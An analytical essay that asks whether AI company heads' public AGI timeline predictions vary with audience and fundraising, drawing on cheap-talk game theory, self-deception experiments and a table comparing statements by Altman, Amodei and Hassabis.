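# Do AI executives' timeline claims change with audience and timing?

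## The question and the competing explanations

The heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies regularly say in public when they expect AI to match humans or begin improving itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI have all done so. A timeline claim is a statement that a named AI capability will arrive by some date or within some period. The capability is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though speakers define it differently.

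Outsiders have good reason to listen to these executives, who see unreleased models and internal test results before outsiders do. But their companies also gain or lose depending on what listeners believe about the future of AI. This raises the questions of whether executives say what they expect or what suits their audience, and whether their claims cluster around fundraising and product launches. An executive can have an interest in a claim, and be wrong about it, without being dishonest.

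### Who is listening, and what they can give

Investors provide very large amounts of capital. In the spring of 2026, DT Next's *High-wire act* reported that OpenAI had raised more than $122 billion over the previous year and was valued at $852 billion. A private company raises this money in funding rounds, where investors buy shares at a negotiated price that implies a value for the whole company.

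A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the US securities regulator. The S-1 includes the prospectus that buyers read, and its risk factors section lists what could go wrong for investors. Anthropic's S-1 became public in October 2026. It runs to 335 pages, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of them deal with risk. The dangers range from the end of humanity to damage to Amodei's reputation, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Securities rules also limit what a company may say in public around an offering, during what is called the quiet period. An executive who stops giving dates in those weeks may simply be following a lawyer's advice.

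Legislators and officials can pass laws that suit a company or hold back laws that don't. In July 2026, Hassabis called for a US-led AI regulator and said in the same appeal that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Shortly before the January 2025 inauguration, Altman told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during the coming presidential term, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*. *The Myth of AGI*, by industry critics Hanna and Bender (2025), argues that promises of AGI also helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. If they are right, predictions that AGI is near can be used to argue both for and against regulation.

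Executives depend on customers for business and on employees for labour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in the spring of 2026 that AGI would come "within the next couple years" and that recent models required people to rebuild their working habits around AI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes both remarks, and a business customer could hear the first as a reason to act on the second. Staff are harder to single out as an audience. DT Next reports that some OpenAI employees kept a private chat jokingly named "Making Sam's Tweets Reality" because they often learned of Altman's plans from social media when everyone else did. Such posts reach investors, officials, customers and staff together, so they are little evidence of how a speaker treats any one group.

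### The parts of a timeline claim

A complete timeline claim has an event, a date, a probability and a condition. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, used to publish one at the end of each year, and *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) reproduces the last of them. The event was AGI, and Legg gave its date and probability together as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of later years, with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. The condition was that nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war.

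Paraphrasing can change even a claim this careful. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives Legg's 2011 forecast as a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. But Legg's forecast was a log-normal curve, whose median lies between its peak and its mean, so his even-odds date was about 2027, roughly a year earlier than the paraphrase has it.

Executives now seldom supply all four parts. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei was "relatively confident" that models would gradually become better than people at almost everything over two or three years. He gave a loosely defined event, a period and a probability in words, but no condition. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more specific about the event. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes his roadmap, which calls for a system with the abilities of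 a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. The dates are clear, but OpenAI still decides what counts as an intern, and a target that a company sets for itself is not quite a forecast.

The predicted date also needs to be distinguished from the stated horizon, which is the time between the claim and that date. In January 2025, Hassabis thought AGI was "probably a handful of years away". In June 2025 he said it would begin to happen in 2030. In May 2026 he told Axios that he still broadly expected it around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). NDTV's *AI Surpassing Humans Debate Heats Up As Google AI Boss Tightens Timeline* treated this last statement as news of an earlier arrival, but his horizon had shrunk from about five years to about four mostly because time had passed. The suspicious pattern is the reverse, in which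 a speaker says "a few years" every year, keeping the horizon fixed and pushing the date back without announcing a change.

### When only the definition moves

OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender quote, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hassabis uses the term to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. In 2024, Musk used it to mean AI "smarter than the smartest human".

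A forecaster might expect AI to outperform people at most paid work by 2028 and to match every human cognitive ability by 2032. Asked when AGI will arrive, she would say 2028 if she were using the charter's definition and 2032 if she were using Hassabis's. Someone who heard both answers a week apart, without the definitions, would wrongly conclude that she had changed her forecast by four years.

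Executives' timeline claims may differ because they refer to different things. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but his test was whether an AI agent could make a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2025 prediction that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, which may not be the same event as the AGI that OpenAI puts a date on. When Brockman says OpenAI is "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, the figure is easy to misread as a probability, but he is estimating progress, which has no agreed scale.

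Altman's use of the term "AGI" has also changed, which a comparison of his predicted dates alone would miss. In late 2024 he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less", and that a long period would separate it from superintelligence. Heath, writing in The Verge, interpreted this as an attempt to lower expectations. In August 2026 Altman told TIME that before the end of the year OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI, and he tied the idea closely to a model's ability to invent new things. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), which summarises the interview, compares this with OpenAI's official definition, which concerns economically valuable work and does not mention invention.

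Hanna and Bender think people mostly define AGI in ways that suit their own finances. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, which has an obvious commercial motive. The motive is much less obvious for Hassabis, because his demanding definition makes it harder to declare success. Definitions also don't account for all disagreement between speakers. Musk's definition in 2024 was arguably as demanding as Hassabis's, yet he expected AI to meet it within two years.

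### Three explanations

The sincere-belief hypothesis holds that executives tell every audience what they privately expect. Their claims may still change over time, because models improve and people revise their views. The strategic-messaging hypothesis holds that executives adjust their claims to what each audience will reward. A third possibility is motivated belief, in which executives believe their claims, but an interest in those claims being true, or in persuading others of them, has biased the belief. Someone who has staked a career on AGI, hired people who share the conviction and spent years explaining it to investors may give too much weight to favourable evidence without noticing, and so make sincere but unreliable predictions about when AGI will arrive.

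Motivated belief matters as a third explanation because public debate usually offers only candour or salesmanship. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a close reading of one essay by Altman and one by Amodei, comes closest to this third view. Barkett accepts that such essays may protect valuations and manage the risk of regulation, but finds this account incomplete because it assumes the executives' interests existed before they wrote. Barkett argues that writing as humanity's guide to the future helps create the role whose interests the essay then expresses. The evidence is that the two men use the same rhetorical moves, even though they are rivals with every reason to sound different. This suggests something about the position they share, but it doesn't show what either man believes.

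Different explanations can also apply to different parts of one claim. At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Hassabis said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", the singularity being a supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. He told the news site Semafor that his side had debated the line beforehand and that he wanted to be "authentic" about what he thought (*Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*). He told Axios that he had used somewhat provocative terms partly to create urgency among governments, economists and the public. He did not say that he chose the date for its effect, and he had already been saying 2030 the year before.

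Strategic motives do not always favor shorter timelines. A near date may attract capital, but it can also alarm regulators, frighten customers or set a deadline that the company then misses. Altman's remark that AGI will "matter much less" makes it seem both nearer and less important. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company tries to sound as normal as possible and plays down the danger, even though its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI. Vague timelines can also be useful because, as Axios observed in early 2025, "a few years" is near enough to tempt people and far enough off for most to forget.

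This flexibility weakens the strategic hypothesis, and its critics should be wary of it too. If short, long and vague timelines can all be called strategic after the fact, no statement could count as evidence against the hypothesis. Its defenders therefore have to say in advance which claim each audience would reward.

### What researchers have and have not studied

A common charge is that these claims are sales talk. Its best-known advocate is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry. In *Promises are cheap*, he argues that technology chiefs have learned that they face no penalty for bold predictions. His example is Musk, who promised in 2019 that a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, and whose car company, Tesla, nonetheless trades at nearly 400 times its earnings. Marcus says that Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman,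 "play the same game". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, from the summer of 2026, he added that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job, and complained that none of the speakers had defined "Singularity".

Marcus has a point that if a missed date carries no penalty, listeners lose one ordinary reason to trust the forecast. But people often make sincere errors, so a missed prediction doesn't show that an executive was insincere. Others take the executives at their word. NDTV reasons that someone of Hassabis's standing would not offer dates he thought unattainable, but this assumes there is a penalty for missing them, which Marcus disputes. Defenders also cite what founders said privately and in earlier years, though those statements are mostly about the danger of extinction and much less about dates.

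Academic work has not settled the matter. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles", competitive pressure and the wish to lead the race, but cites no source for this. The paper, which is presented as theoretical, analyses statements and documents without a statistical test. The sentence about funding cycles follows five claims made by Legg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis between 2011 and 2025, listed without funding dates. Altman's two claims are about different events, since the first puts superintelligence "a few thousand days" away and the second is that OpenAI knows how to build AGI. The paper also assumes from the start that people mobilise hype deliberately, so strategy is closer to a premise than a finding. The link to funding may be real, but it still needs a quantitative test.

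Other studies hold the audience fixed or do not analyze it. Barkett compares two essays for general readers to avoid the differences that a shareholder letter and congressional testimony would introduce, which are the differences at issue here. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) covers more executives, along with venture capitalists, but uses only two published texts from each, all of them book chapters, opinion pieces or blog posts. Repeated searches of a preprint archive and the open web found no published study that codes executives' timeline claims by audience and date.

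The closest thing to a dataset is Keenable's web compilation *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, which lists 44 failed predictions by 30 named people, with the year of each statement and its deadline. Its compilers say they do not judge motives. They left out predictions that came true, so the list cannot show even how often a speaker was wrong.

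## What each explanation predicts

For more than forty years, economists have modeled how someone with private knowledge and a stake in the outcome talks to someone who has to act. Executives' timeline claims pose a similar problem, so these models can supply the advance predictions that the strategic-messaging hypothesis needs. The models also show that strategic speech need not fool anybody and can be hard to detect in a speaker's public statements.

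### Why cheap talk is vague

Cheap talk is communication that carries no penalty for the speaker and that listeners cannot verify when they hear it. Timeline claims come close to this, because nobody can check today whether AGI will arrive in 2029 and, if Marcus is right, people face little penalty for having been wrong.

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something, called the state, that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2024), work through the simplest version, in which the receiver wants the action to equal the state and the sender wants it to equal the state plus a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and the one they wanted, and the message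 doesn't directly affect either loss.

Suppose the sender is an AI executive, the receivers are investors, and the state is the nearness of AGI on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. To give the scale some meaning, let 0 be twenty years away and 1 be now. The investors' action is the arrival date they plan for. With b = 0.1, the executive wants them to plan for AGI two years sooner than she privately expects it. (These numbers are invented, like the other payoffs and probabilities applied to executives below.)

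An executive would not honestly state the exact date she expects, because she would always gain by naming a slightly earlier one. If she expected AGI in ten years and investors took her at her word, she would say eight. Investors who knew this would add two years to whatever she said, so she would have to say six to convince them of eight, and so on.

Broad messages can survive, because the executive can no longer shade by a little. She can only jump to a different category, which may overshoot. Say she has two messages, "soon" and "not soon", and switches between them at some state x. Investors who hear "not soon" plan for the middle of the lower range, x/2. Investors who hear "soon" plan for the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. An executive exactly at x must like the two plans equally, or her neighbours on one side would switch messages. She wants x + 0.1, so that point has to lie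 halfway between the plans:

x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = 0.3.

The executive says "soon" whenever she expects AGI within fourteen years. Investors who hear "soon" plan for AGI in seven years, and those who hear "not soon" plan for it in seventeen. An executive who expects AGI in fifteen years would like them to plan for thirteen. Seventeen is closer to thirteen than seven is, so she says "not soon", even though this leaves investors somewhat less excited than she would like.

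A third message doesn't fit because, as Wolitzky shows, each range has to be 4b (here 0.4) wider than the one below it. Even if the lowest range had almost no width, the next two would need widths of about 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. Three messages become possible only when the bias is below 1/12, or twenty months in this example. At a bias of five years or more, even two messages are impossible, and talk conveys nothing. This illustrates Crawford and Sobel's central result that the sender can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

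"Soon" covers 70 per cent of the possibilities, so investors learn rather little from hearing it. They would have planned for a ten-year timeline if they had heard nothing. "Soon", the claim that suits the speaker, shortens that timeline by three years to seven, while "not soon" lengthens it by seven years to seventeen.

Investors in this model know the executive's bias, allow for it, and plan for the right date on average. But her claims give them less information than truthful ones would, which hurts both sides. Her expected loss is about four times what it would be if she could commit to telling the truth.

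Real investors may be more trusting than this. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) covers variants in which some senders are always honest and some receivers take every message literally, or in which lying makes the sender slightly worse off. Under fairly mild conditions, either change rules out the worst outcome in the example, where investors ignore everything the executive says. Without such a change, that outcome is always possible.

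The example also assumes that an executive who thinks AGI is far off wants investors to plan for a later date than one who thinks it is near. This seems plausible to me for a company that could go bankrupt by building data centres ten years too early. But if an executive wants as much capital as possible whatever the truth, investors can't learn anything from her about a single date, because she would always send the message that raised the most. Sobel lists cheap talk about quality among the cases where communication fails for this reason. So how informative an executive's timeline is depends partly on whether she would want less money if she expected AGI later.

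Comparisons are a partial exception. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which good sells. The seller can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, an executive could be believed when she says that AI will automate programming before laboratory science, even if her dates for both are uninformative. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, because even a slight private preference between the goods might determine what the seller says.

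Hard evidence helps more. Sobel shows that if a sender can prove that the state is at least as high as its true value, all of the sender's private information is revealed. The sender with the best evidence shows it, then the next best does, and listeners take silence as bad news. An AI company can provide some of this evidence by releasing a model. A claim about unseen internal progress deserves less weight than a demonstration, although a company may have good reasons to keep a model private and no demonstration today can verify a date years away.

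In the model, a strategic speaker can still give a coarse message such as "a few years," but an honest person who doesn't know would say the same thing. Vagueness is therefore not a sign of strategy.

### When investors and officials both listen

An AI executive rarely has only one audience. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) examine how the presence of one audience affects what a sender can credibly tell another. Their model has two possible states, and in each state the sender has a gain, possibly negative, from each audience believing the truth instead of the opposite. Honest talk with one audience in private is possible only if the sender's gain from that audience is not negative in either state. In public the sender has to tell both audiences the same thing, so only the sum of the gains from the two audiences in each state matters.

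| Executive's gain from listeners believing the truth (invented) | AGI is near | AGI is far |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | +3 | −2 |
| Officials | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +1 |

This executive always wants investors to think AGI is near and officials to think it is far, so neither group can trust what she says in private. In public, she does better by telling the truth whether AGI is near or far, because a lie that helps her with one audience hurts her more with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It is fragile. If misleading investors when AGI is far were worth 4 instead of 2, the bottom right figure would fall to −1 and her public claims would no longer be credible.

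The second audience can also stop a speaker from being honest with the first, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. In their example, a firm could be candid with investors but wants to discourage a rival from entering its business. If financing matters more to the firm, it tells the truth in public and the rival learns from it. If deterring the rival matters more, investors can no longer trust the firm's public statements. The leading AI companies are in a similar position, since their competitors can read their interviews.

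Mutual discipline requires the audiences to give a speaker opposing incentives, and for AI timelines they may not. If predicting a near date helps an executive with both investors and officials, addressing them together does not restrain her.

She may also do best by saying nothing definite. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, both of whom will stay as long as they think they have a fair chance. Any credible announcement about the promotion would drive one of them away, so the boss prefers to reveal nothing. If investors already act as though AGI is near while officials act as though it is far, an executive who likes both reactions has the same reason to be vague.

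In a laboratory experiment with one sender and several receivers, Battaglini and Makarov (*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*) found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed how the sender and the first audience communicated.

All this complicates the most obvious test of strategic messaging, which uses a matched pair, meaning two statements by one speaker about the same event, made close in time to different audiences. The audience gap is the difference between the two in stated horizon or confidence. But a strategic executive who expects reporters to repeat every remark will choose the claim that does best with all her audiences combined and repeat it everywhere, so she will show no gap. The absence of a gap is therefore good evidence of sincerity only when the speaker expected her remarks to stay private.

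It would also help to have statements where misrepresentation has a downside for the speaker. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, starts from the observation that people usually communicate through several channels, and that some of them carry this downside. We would learn more from a gap between an interview and one of those channels than from a gap between two interviews.

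### Believing one's own pitch

Neither model allows for an executive who has persuaded herself. Economists have proposed more than one reason why such motivated belief might persist.

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) start from the pleasure people take in looking forward to a good future. A little optimism increases that pleasure immediately and does almost no harm, because decisions close to the best one are nearly as good. The harm grows quickly as the bias gets larger, so in their theory people settle on moderate optimism. This could apply to anyone, but executives also have to persuade people for a living, and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better.

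Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested Trivers's idea on 288 people in Munich. Everyone took a fifteen-question intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters then told half of them, but not the other half, that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the persuasion began, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two. The experimenters paid for these answers in a way that gave participants the best expected payoff for answering honestly, and stressed that no other participant would ever see them.

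Exactly half of all participants were in the top two, so accurate answers would have averaged 50 per cent. People who did not know about the coming interviews averaged 57.8 per cent, while those who expected to have to persuade someone averaged 62.0 per cent. They had no reason to lie at this point and would have lost money by lying, so the difference of about four percentage points is evidence that expecting to persuade someone changed what they believed.

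The first experiment was fairly weak evidence on its own. The p-value was 0.049, and the result is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level if one unusually pessimistic person in the uninformed group is left out. But Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 more people and found a larger difference, 60.8 per cent against 54.4, with a p-value of 0.006. I find the combined evidence fairly convincing for the setting they studied.

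They also tested whether self-deception makes people more persuasive. Before the interviews, each persuader received a hint about their result that was right three times in four, so luck alone made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. In the interview, persuaders could say only one sentence, giving their chance of being in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the listener's estimate by about a third of a point, and most of that effect remained after accounting for the number the speaker gave. A confident person's manner therefore seems to persuade listeners. In a third of the sessions, the listeners first took a short lesson in detecting lies, but the randomisation failed, so those results are hard to interpret.

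Students judging their own test scores are doing something very different from a chief executive forecasting AGI. However, Schwardmann and van der Weele cite work by Smith, Trivers and von Hippel in which wanting to persuade others about an external event also distorted people's beliefs. That makes it more plausible that the finding extends to forecasts, but we can't use it to estimate how many years a multibillion-dollar funding round might take off someone's private timeline.

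The order in which people learn about the incentive and see the evidence also matters. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), an experiment on investment advice, found that learning about the incentive before evaluating the options affected advisers' own beliefs about the investments. Biased advice persisted when advisers had even a minimal justification for it and disappeared when the experimenters removed every justification. The head of an AI company knows what she would like to be true long before each new result arrives, and she can easily find justifications in the evidence about AGI.

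### Optimists start AI companies

Executives could be too optimistic as a group even if none of them lied or deceived themselves. Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) shows that people who choose the course they think most likely to succeed tend to choose one whose chances they have overestimated, because overestimates make options look better.

Suppose a hundred equally well-informed people estimate the chance of AGI within ten years. The right answer is 30 per cent, and honest errors spread their estimates between 10 and 60. The people near 60 are much more likely to start an AGI company than the people near 10. A journalist who interviews only founders will therefore hear an average well above 30 per cent, although nobody has changed their belief and everyone has answered truthfully.

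The same process continues inside the company. In *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, Van den Steen (2005) argues that a manager with strong beliefs attracts employees who share them, and that hiring such a manager may be optimal. Investors presumably sort themselves in a similar way. An executive surrounded by people who joined because they agreed with her will hear a lot of agreement, but it is weaker evidence that she is right than it seems.

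Selection predicts that executives will give earlier dates than a control group of forecasters who see the same progress but have no company to finance, even if the executives aren't exaggerating. This makes the common argument that earlier dates show exaggeration less persuasive. Selection also weakens another common argument, that an executive who misses a date and blames outside circumstances was never serious. In Van den Steen's 2004 model, rational people attribute their failures to outside factors and their successes to their own choices, and they overestimate how precise their estimates are.

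A speaker's average optimism is therefore weak evidence about her honesty. It is more useful to check whether her claims change with her audience or incentives, since selection gives no reason to expect that they would.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table shows what I would expect under each hypothesis from a speaker who defines the event the same way throughout. I count selection as a form of sincere belief, because a selected optimist reports what she expects.

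| Evidence | Sincere belief | Strategic messaging | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience gap | None, apart from noise | A gap where audiences reward different claims and the speaker expects privacy; otherwise perhaps none | None, apart from noise |
| Clustering in time | More claims around launches, when there is news; no shift in the predicted date because of fundraising | The predicted date moves in the rewarded direction around fundraising, then may move back | The predicted date may move before a round, in private as well as in public |
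| Private statements | Match public ones | Differ from public ones in the direction the audience rewards | Match public ones |
| Costly actions | Fit the stated horizon | Fit a different, private horizon | Fit the stated horizon |
| Response to new evidence | Good and bad news of equal strength count equally | Depends on what the audience will notice and reward | Good news counts for more than bad, even in private |

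Sincere and motivated belief give the same predictions for audience gaps, private statements and costly actions. An executive who has talked herself into a 2028 forecast will give her co-founder the same date and hire on that basis. An internal message that matches a public forecast counts against the strategic hypothesis, but it can't show that the forecast is unbiased.

The clustering of claims around company events distinguishes the explanations only under favorable conditions. A sincere forecaster may speak more often around a product launch, and she may also bring her date forward if the new model surprised her. A shift around a funding round with no technical news nearby would be harder to reconcile with sincerity. Even then, the executive might have knowingly shaded her claim, or she might have convinced herself while spending three months convincing investors. Statements she made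 in the same weeks and expected to remain private could help show which happened.

An executive's response to evidence offers the best chance of telling motivated belief from sincere belief, but it is difficult to use. In a 2016 draft, Schwardmann and van der Weele reported that people who expected to persuade others were significantly less responsive to objective feedback. The abstract of the published article omits this finding, so I would not rely on it. An honest person with a strong prior view also changes their mind slowly. It is more telling if an executive brings her date forward after a good result but leaves it alone after an equally strong bad one. Whether two results are equally strong is debatable, though, and only a control group's reactions to the same news offer much of a check.

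Comparing people's private timelines before and after they join an AI company might also help distinguish motivated belief from selection. If motivated belief is at work, their timelines should shorten after they join, whereas if selection explains the optimism, their timelines should already have been short.

### How much one audience gap is worth

A Bayes factor is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by the Bayes factor gives the odds after the observation.

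Suppose, using invented numbers, that a matched pair has a 0.6 probability of showing an audience gap if the executive is strategic and 0.3 if she is sincere. The second number is well above zero because sincere people round, answer slightly different questions and use terms loosely. Finding a gap then doubles the odds that she is strategic (a Bayes factor of 0.6/0.3 = 2). Someone who began at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent, while someone who began at 4 to 1 against should move only to 2 to 1 against, or about 33 per cent.

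The absence of a gap is evidence for sincerity. Its probability is 0.4 under strategy and 0.7 under sincerity, so even odds become 4 to 7, or about a 36 per cent probability of strategy. If the executive knew that reporters would repeat both statements, the probability of a gap under strategy might fall from 0.6 to 0.35. The Bayes factor for finding a gap would then be below 1.2, and neither result would change the odds much.

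Including motivated belief as a third hypothesis also changes the calculation. If each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third, and motivated belief produces a gap as often as sincerity does, with probability 0.3, then one gap raises strategy to 50 per cent and lowers the other two to 25 per cent each. Strategy is still twice as likely as sincerity, but no more likely than the other two combined. Further gaps would raise its probability if they were independent, but two interviews from the same week on the same talking points are closer to one observation than to two.

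## Statements to investors, legislators and the public compared

Executives rarely make comparable claims to different audiences. They talk to investors about products and revenue, to legislators about danger and national strength, and to interviewers about whatever they are asked. The statements below, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were made close enough together in time to compare, although the event being predicted often differs as well as the audience. Dates in brackets convert periods such as "two to three years" into calendar time.

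| Speaker | When | Audience | Event | Date given | Confidence | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2023 | Investors | Makers of the best models pull too far ahead to catch | "2025/26 models" | "We believe" | Pitch deck |
| Amodei | July 2023 | Senators | AI can supply every missing step of a biological attack | 2–3 years (mid-2025 to mid-2026) | "Substantial risk" | Written testimony |
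| Amodei | July 2023 | Senators | Truly autonomous AI | "Maybe not much longer" than 2–3 years | "Maybe" | Spoken exchange |
| Amodei | About a week later | Podcast listeners | AI becomes a real problem for biological security | 2–3 years | "Every sign" | Answer |
| Amodei | Same interview | Podcast listeners | AI seems like a well-educated person for an hour | 2–3 years | "Could happen" | Answer |
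| Altman | Around January 2025 | Donald Trump | The industry delivers AGI | By January 2029 | Not reported | Private remark |
| Altman | January 2025 | Bloomberg's readers | AGI | By January 2029 | "Probably" | Interview |
| Altman | May 2025 | Senators | AGI | By January 2029 | "Confident" | Written testimony |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Wall Street Journal's audience | AI better than people at almost everything | 2–3 years (by early 2028) | "Relatively confident" | Interview |
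| Anthropic | March 2025 | White House science office | "Powerful AI systems" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expects it | Written submission |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | Axios's readers | AGI | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | Broad expectation | Interview |
| Hassabis | July 2026 | Officials and the public | AGI | "A few short years" | "Probably" | Appeal for a regulator |

None of the twelve statements includes a numerical probability, so any comparison of confidence has to rely on words such as "probably". The two private statements reached the public through the press. TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's deck, and the New York Times reported Altman's remark to Trump.

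### Similar dates, different events

The deck is the most useful item in the table, because Anthropic presumably wrote it for investors alone. The company was raising its Series C round and, according to AIwire (2023), which relays TechCrunch's report, wanted $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* adds that Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Anthropic also claimed, in a passage quoted by AIwire, that nobody would later be able to catch the makers of the best "2025/26 models", which gave investors who believed it a reason to hurry.

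A few months later, Amodei testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts examined whether AI could help someone carry out a biological attack. AI systems at the time could fill in some of the difficult steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that in "2-3 years" AI systems would fill in all of them unless developers and governments took precautions.

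Two to three years from July 2023 is mid-2025 to mid-2026, so the investors and the senators heard almost the same dates. Investors heard that a few companies would gain a lead that no one could overcome, while senators heard about a grave threat to national security. The similar dates are only weak evidence of sincerity. Someone who sincerely expected a large jump in capability around then could have told each audience about the consequence that concerned it most, but a strategic speaker might have chosen the same dates because a near date gives investors a reason to invest now and senators a reason to legislate now.

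About a week after the hearing, Amodei repeated the biological forecast on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast when Patel asked about it. The testimony was still fresh in Patel's mind, so Amodei could hardly have given a different answer, and the repetition is little evidence that his claims stay the same across audiences.

Patel also asked when AI would reach roughly human level. Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold. He thought a fairly modest one, a model that seems like a "generally well educated human" through an hour or so of conversation, could be reached in two or three years unless companies or governments slowed progress for safety reasons. His written testimony doesn't forecast when AI would reach that threshold. But he had made an equally bold claim to the senators, that within the same period AI might "facilitate extraordinary insights" across many sciences.

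The deck and the podcast seem to conflict over AI's effect on the economy. In the deck, Anthropic told investors that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". On the podcast, Amodei said that a model at the educated-human level might not "seriously change how the economy works". When Patel asked why not, Amodei said that companies often need someone better than the average person, and that customers take time to fit a chatbot into their work even when it could in principle do the job. Both statements can be true, because models could begin to automate large portions of the economy well before they transform it, and the deck's sentence about automation has no date of its own. Investors would still have had good reason to want to hear about the delays Amodei described.

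In a second interview with Patel about three years later, Amodei said that the underlying technology had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of one or two years is large for a forecast of two to three years. He doesn't seem to regard his dates as precise to within a few months, so a gap of that size between two of his statements is hard to interpret.

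Altman gave the same deadline to a president-elect in private, to business readers and to senators. Around the time he reportedly told Trump that AGI would arrive during the coming presidential term, which ends in January 2029, he told Bloomberg that it would "probably" do so, according to Time. Four months later, in *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he told the Senate Commerce Committee that OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office.

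This is better evidence than three interviews would be, because one of the remarks was private. If Altman had told Trump 2027 and Bloomberg 2035, that would be strong evidence against the sincere-belief hypothesis. But he had no obvious reason to give them different dates. Trump might like to hear that AGI will arrive during his term, and investors who read Bloomberg might like to hear that it is less than four years away. Altman also had to assume that a politician might repeat what he said.

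Altman's confidence did rise, from "probably" in January to "confident" in May. He may have spoken differently to senators, or OpenAI may have learned something in between. He may also use stronger language in prepared texts than in conversation. In a January blog post quoted by Axios, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build AGI. He therefore used the stronger word in two prepared texts, one for the public and one for senators, and the weaker word in conversation. Knowing how to build AGI is a different claim from expecting to finish it by 2029, but the pattern is a reason not to attribute the change to the senators.

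Altman's attempt to lower public expectations in January 2025 is also consistent with what he appears to have told Trump, that AGI was near. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration, that Altman was trying to calm the excitement online. He was denying a rumour that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret, which he could do while still expecting AGI by 2029.

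Altman's forecasts about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, also need careful comparison. In the January blog post he wrote that in 2025 "we may see" the first agents join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. In May he told senators that in 2025 "we will release" agents able to make doctor's appointments and help run a business. The second event was easier to bring about, because OpenAI decides when to release a product but not whether the product changes other companies' output. The change from "may" to "will" may therefore reflect the easier event as well as growing confidence before a new audience.

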